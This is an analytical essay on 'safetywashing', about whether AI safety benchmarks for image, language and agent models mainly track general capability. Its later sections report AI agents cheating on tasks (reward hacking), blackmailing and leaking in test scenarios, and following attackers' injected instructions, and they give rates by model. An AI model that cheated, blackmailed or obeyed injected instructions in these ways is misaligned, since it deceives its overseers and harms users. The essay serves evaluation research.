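By 2021, vision researchers had shown that scores on many distribution-shift tests follow ordinary accuracy, but most of them treated this as a fact about how classifiers generalise. In 2024, Ren and colleagues treated it as a problem for AI safety and ran a similar check on safety tests for language and image models. They called the problem "safetywashing", a term that had first appeared in writing about two years earlier.

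### Where the word comes from

The word "safetywashing" seems to have first appeared in writing in Adam Scholl's *Safetywashing* (2022), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about AI risk. Scholl based the word on "greenwashing". His example of greenwashing was the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spends little on a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and many millions on television advertisements about it. He expected that as AI alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would have reason to exaggerate how much their projects helped it. He already saw this in a company that was training networks to use every software interface in the world and called this the safest path to general intelligence.

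The word may be older in speech. A commenter under the post recalled hearing "safety-washing" often among AI ethics researchers in 2018, and Scholl replied that he had searched for the word before writing and found little. *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) listed tactics that AI companies use, including conflating safety with other things people want from AI.

Dan Hendrycks also replied to Scholl, recommending his "X-Risk Sheets", a questionnaire in which researchers who claim that a paper reduces the risk of a catastrophe explain how it does so and give evidence that they are not just advancing capabilities. Another commenter objected that one can find some story in which most AI papers help. The 2024 paper, for which Hendrycks supplied the idea, instead measures how strongly scores on safety benchmarks correlate with general capabilities.

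Ren and colleagues define safetywashing as passing off techniques as safety research when they "do not disproportionately contribute to the safety properties of AI systems". Even a researcher who sincerely reports a higher ImageNet-A score as safety progress is safetywashing if the gain is only what better general accuracy would bring. Ren and colleagues want differential safety progress, meaning an improvement in safety beyond the improvement in general capability. They contrast AI, where safety and capability are entangled, with ordinary computing, where it is fairly easy to tell a faster program from a more secure one.

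This broader sense of "safetywashing" has caught on. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), for example, uses the word for ordinary scaling (more parameters or computing power) that passes as safety progress.

### One number for general capability

To find out whether safety tests mostly follow capability, Ren and colleagues first built a measure of capability. For language models, they used twelve general tests, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (common sense). They put the results in a matrix $B$ with one row per model and one column per test. The main panel had 26 chat models, fine-tuned for conversation, and a second panel had 27 base models without that fine-tuning.

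They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others. Then they computed the first principal component, the list of weights (with a total length of 1) for which the weighted sum of a model's scores varies most from model to model:

$$\text{PC}_1 = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \text{Var}(Bw), \qquad \text{Capabilities score}_i = (B\cdot \text{PC}_1)_i .$$

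The resulting scores range from 4.85 for Mistral's open model Mixtral 8x22B to −7.56 for the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen models. A score only has meaning relative to the other models in the panel, so Ren and colleagues had to recompute every score to include GPT-4o. They left out two of the tests when they did.

The component accounts for 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models. This figure contains little information beyond how strongly the tests correlate with each other. If $b$ tests all had the same correlation $r$ with one another, the first component would give them equal weights and account for a share of

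$$\frac{1+(b-1)\,r}{b}$$

of the variation. Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of 67.5% between the capability tests for chat models. With twelve tests the formula then gives about 70%, close to the measured share.

The last step compares this score with a safety test. Ren and colleagues flip the sign of the safety score where necessary, so that a higher number always means a safer model, and compute the Spearman correlation across models. This measure uses only the order of the models. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s rank on capability and its rank on safety, and no two models tie, then

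$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

for $n$ models. The result is 100% for identical orders and −100% for reversed ones. A negative value means that the more capable models tend to be less safe on that test.

Ren and colleagues offer two comparisons to help interpret these numbers. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests meant to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. Capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. If a safety test correlates about that strongly with the capabilities score, they see little reason to treat it as a measure of something else. They call correlations below 40% low, but they do not derive this limit from anything or set an exact threshold for a high correlation. They also say that a low correlation does not show that a safety test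 is good, because a test with random scores would have one too.

For image models, Ren and colleagues use ImageNet accuracy alone as the measure of capability, rather than a principal component of a matrix. The capabilities correlation of an image benchmark is therefore the rank correlation between the benchmark and ImageNet accuracy, which is nearly the comparison that Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues had already plotted. ImageNet accuracy is also a narrow measure of general capability. The original CLIP study, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, raised its model's ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, by fitting one last layer to ImageNet labels, which did not make the model more capable in general.

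### ImageNet-A and attacks

The table shows the results for image models. The numbers of networks come from the lists in the appendix of Ren and colleagues.

| Test | Networks listed | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-A | 63 standard networks | 97.9% |
| PGD attack, at most 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel | 63 adversarially trained networks and a plain ResNet-50 | −41.8% |
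| Brier score | 27 standard networks | 98.5% |
| Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error | The same 27 | 15.2% |

The main text gives slightly different numbers, with 63 adversarially trained networks for the attack and 44 standard networks for the calibration results. The appendix lists 27 for calibration. Ren and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The 97.9% rank correlation for ImageNet-A means that, among the 63 networks, a network's rank on ImageNet-A typically differs from its rank on ImageNet by only three or four places. The networks range from small ones such as ShuffleNet and MobileNet to ConvNeXt networks pre-trained on the larger ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, and they include a CLIP model. Ten are ResNet-50s trained with augmentation methods that researchers had designed at least partly for robustness, including AugMix and training on stylised pictures. None of these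 methods changed its network's rank enough to break the correlation.

The wide range of networks raises the correlation, as it raised the $r^2$ values in the earlier studies, because almost any test of image recognition will rank a large modern network above MobileNet. The correlation also describes differences between networks, so it doesn't show that everything that raises ImageNet accuracy will raise the ImageNet-A score. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reported a loss of 1.9 points on ImageNet-A alongside the gain of 9.2 points on ImageNet.

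Ren and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-A may have measured something distinct in earlier models but is now largely indistinguishable from overall performance. They do not give separate correlations for older and newer models, so their data do not test the claim about earlier models.

The PGD result is harder to interpret. PGD computes a new attack against each network, and Ren and colleagues conclude from the contrast with ImageNet-A that static tests may be more open to safetywashing than dynamic attacks. But the two correlations come from different sets of networks. The ImageNet-A set contains networks with ordinary training and a few kinds of augmentation, while nearly all the networks in the PGD set were trained against attacks.

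On the PGD list, 52 of the 64 networks are versions of only four designs (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two wider variants of ResNet-50) that differ in the strength of the attacks used in training. Stronger adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean pictures and raises accuracy under attack, so this list will tend to produce a negative correlation whether or not robustness improves as networks get better. The figure of −41.8% probably reflects this trade-off more than any effect of capability. Only six newer networks (ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt models, all trained against attacks of 4 brightness levels) allow a comparison of better designs under the same training attack, and Ren and colleagues do not report a separate correlation for them.

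Standard CIFAR-10 networks provide better evidence that ordinary progress does not solve this problem. As noted earlier, they classify almost no images correctly under an attack of the same size. If most standard networks score near zero, a more accurate one has little room to look more robust. Running both ImageNet-A and PGD on one set of networks would have shown this directly.

Ren and colleagues use adversarial robustness to illustrate how little verbal arguments settle about whether a property is separate from capability. One can argue that robustness is separate, because making a person more resistant to poison does not make them more intelligent, or that it is part of capability, because self-driving cars would be more widely used if they were more robust. Both arguments sound reasonable, but neither would lead someone to predict that ImageNet-A scores follow accuracy and PGD scores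 do not. The same split appears between older and newer attack tests for language models.

### Calibration, and how a score can contain accuracy

A classifier usually attaches a confidence to its answer. It is calibrated if that confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is correct on 70% of the pictures to which it gives 70% confidence. Poor calibration is close to the worry in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a medical classifier is dangerous when it makes its mistakes with high confidence. Ren and colleagues compared two ways of measuring calibration and got almost opposite results.

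Let $C$ be the network's confidence in its predicted class, and let $a(c)$ be its accuracy on the pictures where that confidence is $c$. The RMS calibration error is the typical gap between the two:

$$\text{RMSCE} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\big[(a(C)-C)^2\big]} .$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the network's probabilities and the actual outcomes. The version in the paper covers all classes, but the paper's explanation of the result uses a simpler version that covers only the predicted class. Let $Z$ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The simpler score is the average of $(Z-C)^2$, and lower is better.

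To see what this score contains, take all the pictures with the same confidence $c$ and write $Z-c$ as $(Z-a)+(a-c)$. Squaring this gives three terms. The cross term averages to zero, because $Z$ is equal to $a$ on average. The average of $(Z-a)^2$ is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, $a(1-a)$. Averaging over all confidences then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-C)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C\big[(a(C)-C)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C\big[a(C)\,(1-a(C))\big]}_{\text{refinement}} .$$

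The calibration term is the square of the RMS calibration error. The refinement term is largest for pictures on which the network is right half the time and shrinks toward zero as the network gets closer to always being right, regardless of whether its stated confidence is correct. Most ImageNet networks are right on well over half of the pictures, so greater accuracy lowers this term and improves the Brier score.

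Four invented classifiers show the effect.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Stated confidence | RMS calibration error | Refinement | Brier score (predicted class) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | Always 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| B | 90% | Always 99% | 0.09 | 0.090 | 0.098 |
| C | 75% | Always 75% | 0 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| D | 75% | 100% on half of the pictures, 50% on the rest | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

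B's confidence implies an error rate of 1%, but its actual error rate is 10%, while A's confidence matches its accuracy. B still has a much better Brier score because it is more accurate. Ranking different networks by Brier score therefore mostly ranks them by accuracy rather than calibration. Ren and colleagues do not object to using the Brier score to compare calibration methods on one network, where accuracy stays roughly constant.

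They recommend the RMS calibration error instead, but the comparison of C and D shows a drawback. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the RMS calibration error cannot distinguish them, but only D's confidence shows which half of the pictures a doctor should check. The refinement term does distinguish them. Removing it takes out the influence of accuracy, but also the reward for identifying doubtful cases, which is a large part of what a safety engineer would want from a confidence score. A classifier that guesses at random among 1,000 classes with a stated confidence of 0.1% also has an RMS calibration error of zero, and relative corruption error had the same weakness.

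The language-model results on calibration follow the same pattern, though less neatly than the headline figures suggest. For these results, Ren and colleagues measured capability by accuracy on the same test rather than by the capabilities score. They also subtracted each error from 1, so a positive correlation means that more accurate models have smaller errors. PIQA tests physical common sense, and MedQA consists of medical exam questions.

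| Test | Models | Brier score and accuracy | RMS calibration error and accuracy | The same after temperature tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | Chat | 95.5% | 20.1% | −8.2% |
| MMLU | Base | 98.6% | 2.5% | −35.9% |
| PIQA | Chat | 99.2% | 47.9% | −7.0% |
| PIQA | Base | 98.1% | 31.9% | −11.1% |
| MedQA | Chat | 83.4% | 38.6% | 31.0% |
| MedQA | Base | 98.7% | 41.2% | 12.4% |

Temperature tuning rescales a model's confidence after training without changing its answers. The last column gives the correlations for RMS calibration error after tuning. Ren and colleagues write that their results did not change significantly with the dataset or tuning. That is fair for the Brier score, but for RMS calibration error, two of the six untuned correlations are above the paper's 40% limit, and the tuned ones are mostly negative.

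The 15.2% correlation for image models is also imprecise. With 27 networks, a rough 95% interval runs from about −24% to 50%, and with 44 networks it would still reach a little above 40%. The networks are related to each other, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. RMS calibration error follows accuracy far less closely than the Brier score does, but it may still be related to accuracy.

Ren and colleagues leave out anomaly detection, which they say has no well-established benchmarks. ImageNet-O, the companion set to ImageNet-A, tests anomaly detection. The paper therefore has no result on the other half of the 2016 requirement, that a system should detect when its inputs are unfamiliar.

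### No figure for corruptions

Ren and colleagues give no capabilities correlation for ImageNet-C or any other corruption test in the main text or appendix, so the paper does not show that corruption scores merely measure capability.

*Safetywashing* mentions corruption robustness twice. It cites AugMix and PixMix, two augmentation techniques that Hendrycks helped to develop, among the methods that have produced differential progress, because they made image models markedly more robust without necessarily making them more capable. It also credits early research on corruptions, meaning the work of Hendrycks and Dietterich, with proposing metrics that control for capability, but criticises later research for drifting toward evaluations that correlate more strongly with capabilities. Its example is the CLIP study.

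CLIP is a poor example of this drift, because *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* tested its models on seven natural shifts and reported effective robustness, which adjusts for ordinary accuracy. The drift is easier to see in studies that report plain mean accuracy on ImageNet-C without that adjustment.

The case against corruption scores therefore rests on other studies, whose results are mixed. Hendrycks and Dietterich attributed most of the early gains in mCE to accuracy. Miller and colleagues found nearly straight lines for fog and brightness, but a poor fit for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* found that CLIP's advantage on natural shifts did not extend to ImageNet-C, so the broad web training that helped with sketches and renditions did not necessarily help with noise and blur. Computing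 a correlation on the 63 networks from the ImageNet-A list would be a simple way to add to this evidence.

### Diagnosis and recommendations

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined are closely tied to capability. They name three ways in which capability work passes as safety work.

- Safety by association: work from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher counts as safety research by default, even if the same work by other people would count as ordinary capability research.
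- Public relations: companies report safety scores that rise with capability in order to look responsible, especially under pressure from the public or regulators.
- Grant applications: researchers describe capability work in terms of safety because funders want to pay for safety.

"Safetywashing" offers these as explanations but does not measure how common each one is. Only the second is close to Scholl's butterfly preserve. Association may matter more for image robustness, where the same small group of researchers wrote both the benchmarks and much of the argument that the benchmarks concerned safety.

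Ren and colleagues think that rules about how to use benchmarks, such as comparing safety methods only on the same model, are too weak. Once a safety score becomes popular, there is pressure to raise it by any means, and using a bigger model is often the easiest. They cite a case in which Google DeepMind reported a language model's results on a question-answering task as a safety result, although the task's creators had included it only as a comparison for their bias test. They prefer metrics that control for capability by design, such as the RMS calibration error, which is essentially the Brier score without the refinement term.

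Ren and colleagues' advice on what to work on draws on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton observed that methods tuned to a fixed amount of computing power keep losing to methods that can use more. Among the base language models, the capabilities score and the estimated computing power used in training have a rank correlation of 96.5%. Ren and colleagues infer that a safety property closely tied to capability will probably improve in larger models anyway, so safety researchers should move to problems that remain or get worse with scale. They centre the abstract of the conference version on this advice, asking researchers to prioritise metrics that are not highly correlated with scale.

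On this argument, a high correlation can be good news. If a new training technique made robustness to attacks rise with capability, Ren and colleagues would count that as a success and suggest that researchers work on other problems. They don't conclude that more capable AI is safer overall, since greater capability also makes models more useful for weapons and other malicious purposes.

A high correlation is not enough for the argument, because a rank correlation does not measure how fast a score improves. Ren and colleagues recognise this when they describe the tests most open to safetywashing as those with both a high correlation and a steep slope, but they report no slopes for image models. ImageNet-A meets the slope condition, because its scores climb steeply once networks are more accurate than ResNet-50. If a shift had the same correlation but a shallow slope, better networks would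 still make many errors on it, and the advice to move on would be premature.

Ren and colleagues recommend that people who propose a safety evaluation report its correlation with capability. They also recommend that benchmark designers look for safety properties that do not rise with capability, so that competition on the benchmark produces differential progress. They say developers should claim improved safety only when they have made such progress, and should not present benchmarks that correlate highly with capability as evidence of it. They add that the correlations should be rechecked regularly as training methods change, because a test that does not track capability today may do so later.

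Other researchers have taken up the paper's approach. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic claims about what AI models can do, names the paper as the closest precedent for its method. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines whether benchmarks for AI agents measure safety or general capability.

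## Do safety scores for language models and agents follow capability too?

Ren and colleagues reported only four correlations for image models. Most of their evidence concerns language models and covers tests of ethics, bias, truthfulness, resistance to misuse and hazardous knowledge.

### The 2024 results

The table shows the rank correlation between each safety test and the capabilities score for the main panel of 26 chat models. The capabilities score combines twelve general tests and accounts for 70.8% of the variation in their results. On every safety test, a higher score means a safer model. A jailbreak is an input meant to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

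| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Right answers about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Right answers to reasoning questions that fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing the truth over a common misconception | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that another language model rates highly | 78.7% |
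| GPQA | Right answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| AdvGLUE | Right answers to altered language questions | 65.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| AdvGLUE++ | The same as AdvGLUE, with stronger alterations | 45.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | No preference for stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Jailbreaks (GCG) | Not complying with harmful requests | −28.4% |
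| Jailbreaks (human-written) | The same | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | No biased guesses | −37.3% |
| Jailbreaks (TAP) | Not complying with harmful requests | −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Lack of hazardous knowledge | −81.1% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | The same | −86.0% |
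| WMDP, biology | The same | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues say that developers can raise scores on the first nine tests just by building a more capable model. Nine of twenty is close to their "around half". However, two of the nine, QuALITY and GPQA, are ordinary question-answering tests. They are on the list because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. These researchers are testing a method of supervision, and the model's own score is mostly secondary. Without these two tests the count is seven of eighteen, so the share depends on what one accepts as a safety benchmark.

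Most of the safety tests that correlate highly with capability have right answers. A more capable model knows more about moral norms, just as it knows more about chemistry, so it does better on ETHICS. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how a model behaves, and more capable models tend to do worse on them. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction between knowledge and propensity but warn against relying on it without measuring a test's correlation with capability.

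On the BBQ bias test, the correlation between scores and capability depends on whether the text supplies the answer. It is 76.8% when the text does, because the question then tests reading comprehension, and −37.3% when the text leaves the answer open and the model should not guess.

Ren and colleagues count a wrong answer on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, as the safe one, so its safety score tends to fall as capability rises. Accuracy on WMDP correlates with capability at 81% to 88%, about as strongly as ETHICS does, so WMDP mostly measures capability too. A developer cannot use it to pass off a larger model as a safer one, since larger models score worse, but a weak model will look safe on it because it knows little. WMDP is more useful for checking whether a method has removed the dangerous knowledge from a given model.

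Sycophancy is the clearest case of a safety property that got worse as capability increased. The correlation was almost the same among base models (−65.6%) as among chat models, so chat fine-tuning is unlikely to explain the trend.

### ANLI, ImageNet-A and the GLUE control

ANLI is the closest language counterpart to ImageNet-A. Each question asks the model whether a passage supports a claim. People wrote the questions over several rounds and kept those that fooled the best models of the time, such as BERT and RoBERTa. Both benchmarks are therefore fixed collections of older models' mistakes, and both now rank models in almost the same order as general capability tests.

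Ren and colleagues also ran a control that shows whether making questions harder makes a test less correlated with capability. AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ consist of altered questions from GLUE, an older collection of language tasks. Scores on the same parts of GLUE without alterations had a 61.7% correlation with capability. The correlation for AdvGLUE was 65.5%, so the alterations did not reduce it. For AdvGLUE++ it fell to 45.8%, but with 26 models, a rough 95% interval runs from about 10% to 70%, which includes 61.7%.

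The control compares only the models' rankings. The models may well have answered fewer of the altered questions correctly, just as networks on the accuracy line lose many points on ImageNet-V2 while keeping their ranks.

On jailbreaks, by contrast, more capable models did no better, and Ren and colleagues liken this to the results for PGD attacks. But the distinction between static and dynamic tests does not fit the language results so well. One of the three jailbreak sets is a fixed collection of 1,405 human-written prompts, and the other two are transfer sets, whose prompts were not made afresh for each of the 26 models. A better explanation may be that the tests score different things. A model scores well on ANLI by answering correctly and on a jailbreak test by not complying, which a capable model can fail to do.

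The jailbreak correlations may not be negative. For GCG, a rough 95% interval runs from −60% to 12%. Correlations with training compute are weaker still, between −9.2% and −22.5%, and cover the 21 of 26 models whose compute Ren and colleagues could estimate. The data are better evidence that jailbreak resistance doesn't clearly improve with capability than that it gets worse.

### Four agent benchmarks

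The 2024 panel contains no agents, that is, language models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks in several steps. In July 2026, *Safety, or Just Capability?* reported results for up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks:

- R-Judge shows a model 571 stored records of agents at work, and the model labels each as safe or unsafe.
- InjecAgent measures how often an agent follows instructions that an attacker has placed in the material it reads. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.
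- AgentHarm gives an agent 44 harmful tasks and scores how much of each it completes.
- AgentDojo also tests prompt injection, but only five models completed it.

As a measure of capability, the researchers combined scores on MMLU and GPQA, which test knowledge and reasoning but not tool use.

On R-Judge, the link with capability depended on the metric. Specificity is the share of safe records that a model labels safe, and recall is the share of unsafe records that it labels unsafe. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. F1, the benchmark's official score, is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct.

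| R-Judge metric | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA | Score for always answering "unsafe" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.690 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Specificity | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0 |

So R-Judge scores appear to mostly follow knowledge when measured by F1 but not when measured by specificity, even though the models and their answers are the same.

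The last column of the table shows a more basic fault in F1. If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of $\pi$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2\cdot\pi\cdot 1}{\pi+1} .$$

In R-Judge $\pi$ is 0.527, so a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best specificity of the models compared (0.97), yet its F1 of 0.702 was barely higher than that of the constant answer. Specificity has the opposite fault, because a program that always answers "safe" gets a perfect score. Its low correlation with capability therefore doesn't show that it is a good metric.

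The published scores for the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks allow a rough check on the other two. The rank correlation with developer-reported GPQA scores is about 0.57 for R-Judge's balanced accuracy, 0.29 for InjecAgent and 0.12 for AgentHarm. As in the 2024 results, scores on InjecAgent and AgentHarm, which test what an agent does, follow knowledge much less than scores on R-Judge, which tests what a model can recognise.

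The three benchmarks also ranked the 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score (0.89) and the worst specificity on R-Judge (0.04). The correlation between those two measures was −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 across all 18. Llama-3.1-8B also had the second-lowest GPQA score, and AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so some of the model's apparent safety may be an inability to do the tasks.

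The researchers then compared capability with three outcomes from outside the four benchmarks. As expected, capability correlated at 0.60 with success on multi-step retail tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 after the panel grew to 40. Its correlation with resistance to jailbreaks was 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41. The last figure is positive, whereas the three jailbreak results of 2024 were negative. The test is different and the change between the two panels could be chance, but newer capable models may resist jailbreaks better than their predecessors did. Ren and colleagues wanted the correlations rechecked to catch this kind of change.

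AgentHarm scores did correlate with jailbreak test scores after adjustment for capability. The correlation was 0.72, although the 95% interval is very wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this supports the view that refusal is distinct from knowledge, but it doesn't show that either test measures safety in general.

Finally, the developer seems to matter, since safety differed between developers even among models with similar MMLU and GPQA scores. After adjustment for capability, the developer accounted for 34% of the variation in ranks on the blackmail scenarios and 57% on jailbreaks. With only a few models per developer, some of this would appear by chance, and the researchers gave no significance test for it.

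### Twelve newer models

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour and tested twelve newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on four of them. The four were AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal limits when under pressure to reach a target.

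They measured agreement with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when all the benchmarks rank the models identically. For $m$ benchmarks and $n$ models without ties,

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)}, \qquad \bar\rho = \frac{mW-1}{m-1},$$

where $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank and the average total, and $\bar\rho$ is the average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks. On the eleven models with complete results $W$ was 0.10. Four unrelated rankings would give 0.25 on average, so the benchmarks agreed slightly less than chance, with $\bar\rho$ at about −0.2.

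The InjecAgent ranking, one of the four, contains almost no information, because ten of the eleven models had an attack success rate of zero and the other had 2%. But the disagreement does not come from InjecAgent alone. Without it, $W$ for the other three rankings, recalculated from the rounded scores, is about 0.19, below the 0.33 that unrelated rankings would average.

Li and colleagues did not correlate the scores with capability, but their result limits what such correlations could be. If two tests each have a rank correlation of 0.8 with capability, their correlation with each other must be at least

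$$0.8^2-(1-0.8^2) = 0.28 .$$

An average of −0.2 therefore means the four tests can't all follow capability that closely in the same direction. Some scores could still rise with capability while others fall, and there are hints of this in the individual scores.

| Model | AgentHarm, harmful task completion | AgentDojo, attack success | ODCV-Bench, misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
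| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Higher numbers are worse in every column. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never completed a harmful task for a user in AgentHarm, but the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against them every time. Li and colleagues attribute the successful attacks to the models' skill, since highly capable agents follow all the instructions they encounter, including an attacker's. GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model, was about as safe on AgentHarm and safer on AgentDojo. Capability may therefore help an agent recognise a harmful request and also make it a more effective tool for an attacker.

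Weak agents can also look safe because they fail at harmful tasks, which Li and colleagues call "security by incompetence". Of the 40 benchmarks in their catalogue, 24 report only safety and not how well the agent does its ordinary work, so their scores cannot separate an agent that refuses a harmful task from one that can't do it. Li and colleagues recommend comparing agents at equal usefulness and reporting each benchmark's correlation with capability.

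The catalogue also sorts benchmarks into ten kinds of risk. Robustness is the only kind that no benchmark takes as its main subject, though seven cover it in part. Robustness here means consistent behaviour when somebody rewords a request, when one error leads to others in a long plan, or when the same task runs twice. Agents thus have no established counterpart to ImageNet-C, which tests robustness to ordinary disturbances rather than attacks.

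### Do strong models from different developers cheat at different rates?

Reward hacking, or cheating, means an agent gets a good score without doing the task as intended, for example by copying a solution it finds. It is a useful test case because greater capability could either reduce or increase it. A more capable model might better understand what the user wants, but it should also be better at finding shortcuts.

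The Center for AI Safety, where most of the 2024 paper's co-authors worked, released a benchmark for this in September 2026. *CheatBench* (2026) describes tasks in mathematical research, coding, professional work and other fields, with planted opportunities to cheat. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported cheating rates at launch from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for xAI's Grok 4.6. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of certain game tasks and in 100% of knowledge-work scenarios such as writing reports, so a model's overall rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives later rates, which may not be comparable with those from the launch.

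The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. It says it pays for these public evaluations itself, though it also does private evaluations for AI laboratories. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. The last column gives the rates iAfrica reported.

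| Developer | CheatBench at launch | CheatBench, later rates | Gray Swan's tracker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Astra, 48.2% | – | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% |
| Anthropic | – | Claude Opus 5.5, 11% | Claude Opus 5.5, 4.1% |
| Meta | – | Muse Spark 1.3, 39% | – |
| Google | – | Gemini, 75% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |
| DeepSeek | – | DeepSeek, 75% | – |
| xAI | Grok 4.6, 81.5% | Grok, 78% | Grok 4.7, 50.9% |

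Cheating rates differ widely between developers on both tests, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a low rate on each. The rates can't be compared across the two tests, because the two organisations built different tasks and count different things as cheating. *CheatBench* warns that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the planted opportunities to cheat.

Prompt injection success rates varied just as widely on the tracker. According to iAfrica, the attacks compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Models with published weights, which anyone can download and run, generally did worse than closed ones.

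Neither set of rates shows how cheating correlates with capability. The gaps between models would show that cheating is separate from capability only if the models were about equally capable, and the rates were published without a capability score for each model. Seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the lowest reward-hacking rates on the tracker. If those are also the most capable models on it, the correlation across the whole list could be strong, with more capable models cheating less. The wide spread is equally consistent with differences in how the companies train their models.

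Mantas Mazeika, who worked on both CheatBench and the 2024 paper, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control. Such an instruction gives a model no new skills, so where it works, at least part of the cheating rate must depend on something other than capability.

According to NIST, the American standards agency, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks to measure cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and the more capable models generally cheated more.

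The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to find cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 models and Anthropic's Claude models tended to break the rules in different ways.

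## Does a high correlation with capability show that a benchmark is not measuring safety?

Nine of the twenty language tests that Ren and colleagues examined rank models much as capability tests do, and ImageNet-A ranks image classifiers almost exactly as ImageNet does. It is tempting to conclude that such tests don't measure safety. That conclusion, and the advice that usually comes with it, takes roughly four steps:

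1. The correlation on one panel of models is a property of the benchmark, so another reasonable panel would give about the same number.
2. A benchmark that ranks models as capability tests do is measuring capability, not a separate safety property.
3. A method that raises the score has therefore made the model more capable, not safer.
4. Larger models will raise the score anyway, so safety researchers should work on something else.

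Ren and colleagues are more careful, writing that a high correlation means a benchmark "likely" measures capability. But anyone who dismisses a benchmark because it correlates with capability relies on something close to the first three steps.

### The correlation depends on the models

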